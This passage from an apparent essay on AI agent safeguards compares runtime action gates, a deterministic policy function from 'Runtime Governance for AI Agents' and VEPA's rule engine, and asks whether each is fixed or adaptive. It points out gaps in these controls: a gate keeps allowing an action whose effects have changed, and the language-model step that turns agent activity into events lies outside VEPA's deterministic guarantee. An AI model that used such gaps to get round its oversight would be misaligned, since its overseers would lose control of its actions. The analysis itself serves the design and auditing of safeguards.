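The separation makes classification easier because an inspector can judge the gate on actions and the assistant separately. In the table, the gate belongs with the word filter and the assistant with the planning agent. Ferreira also denies that a thermostat is an agent, partly because no outcome changes how it behaves next time, and outcomes don't change how the two gates behave either. This gives them the same weakness as Gate A. If a permitted action starts to have different effects, the gate will go on permitting it until a person changes the rule. Ferreira's paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well such an assistant would work.

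*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) similarly keeps the rules apart from the agent. Before each step, a policy function takes the agent's record so far and its intended action, and returns the probability that the action would break a rule. The function must be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output. Otherwise the same sequence of actions could lead to different decisions on different days, and nobody could verify the logs.

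A fixed safeguard is easy to classify because its rule is short enough for a person to read and does not compare possible outcomes. Its determinism helps with auditing but is not evidence of passivity, since a chess engine can also be deterministic.

Some safeguards are fixed at one time scale and not at another. *VEPA* (2026) describes rules for language model agents that a program applies deterministically, so the same event under the same rules always leads to the same decision. This guarantee doesn't cover the earlier step, in which a language model translates the agent's raw activity into the standard events that the rules refer to. The rules stay the same between updates, but each update can change them in response to new cases. For a single event, the rules are as fixed as a list of banned words. Over a year, they belong with the classifier that is retrained every Sunday, and a safety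 team would need to find out what score the updates improve and whether that score depends on the effects of earlier rules.
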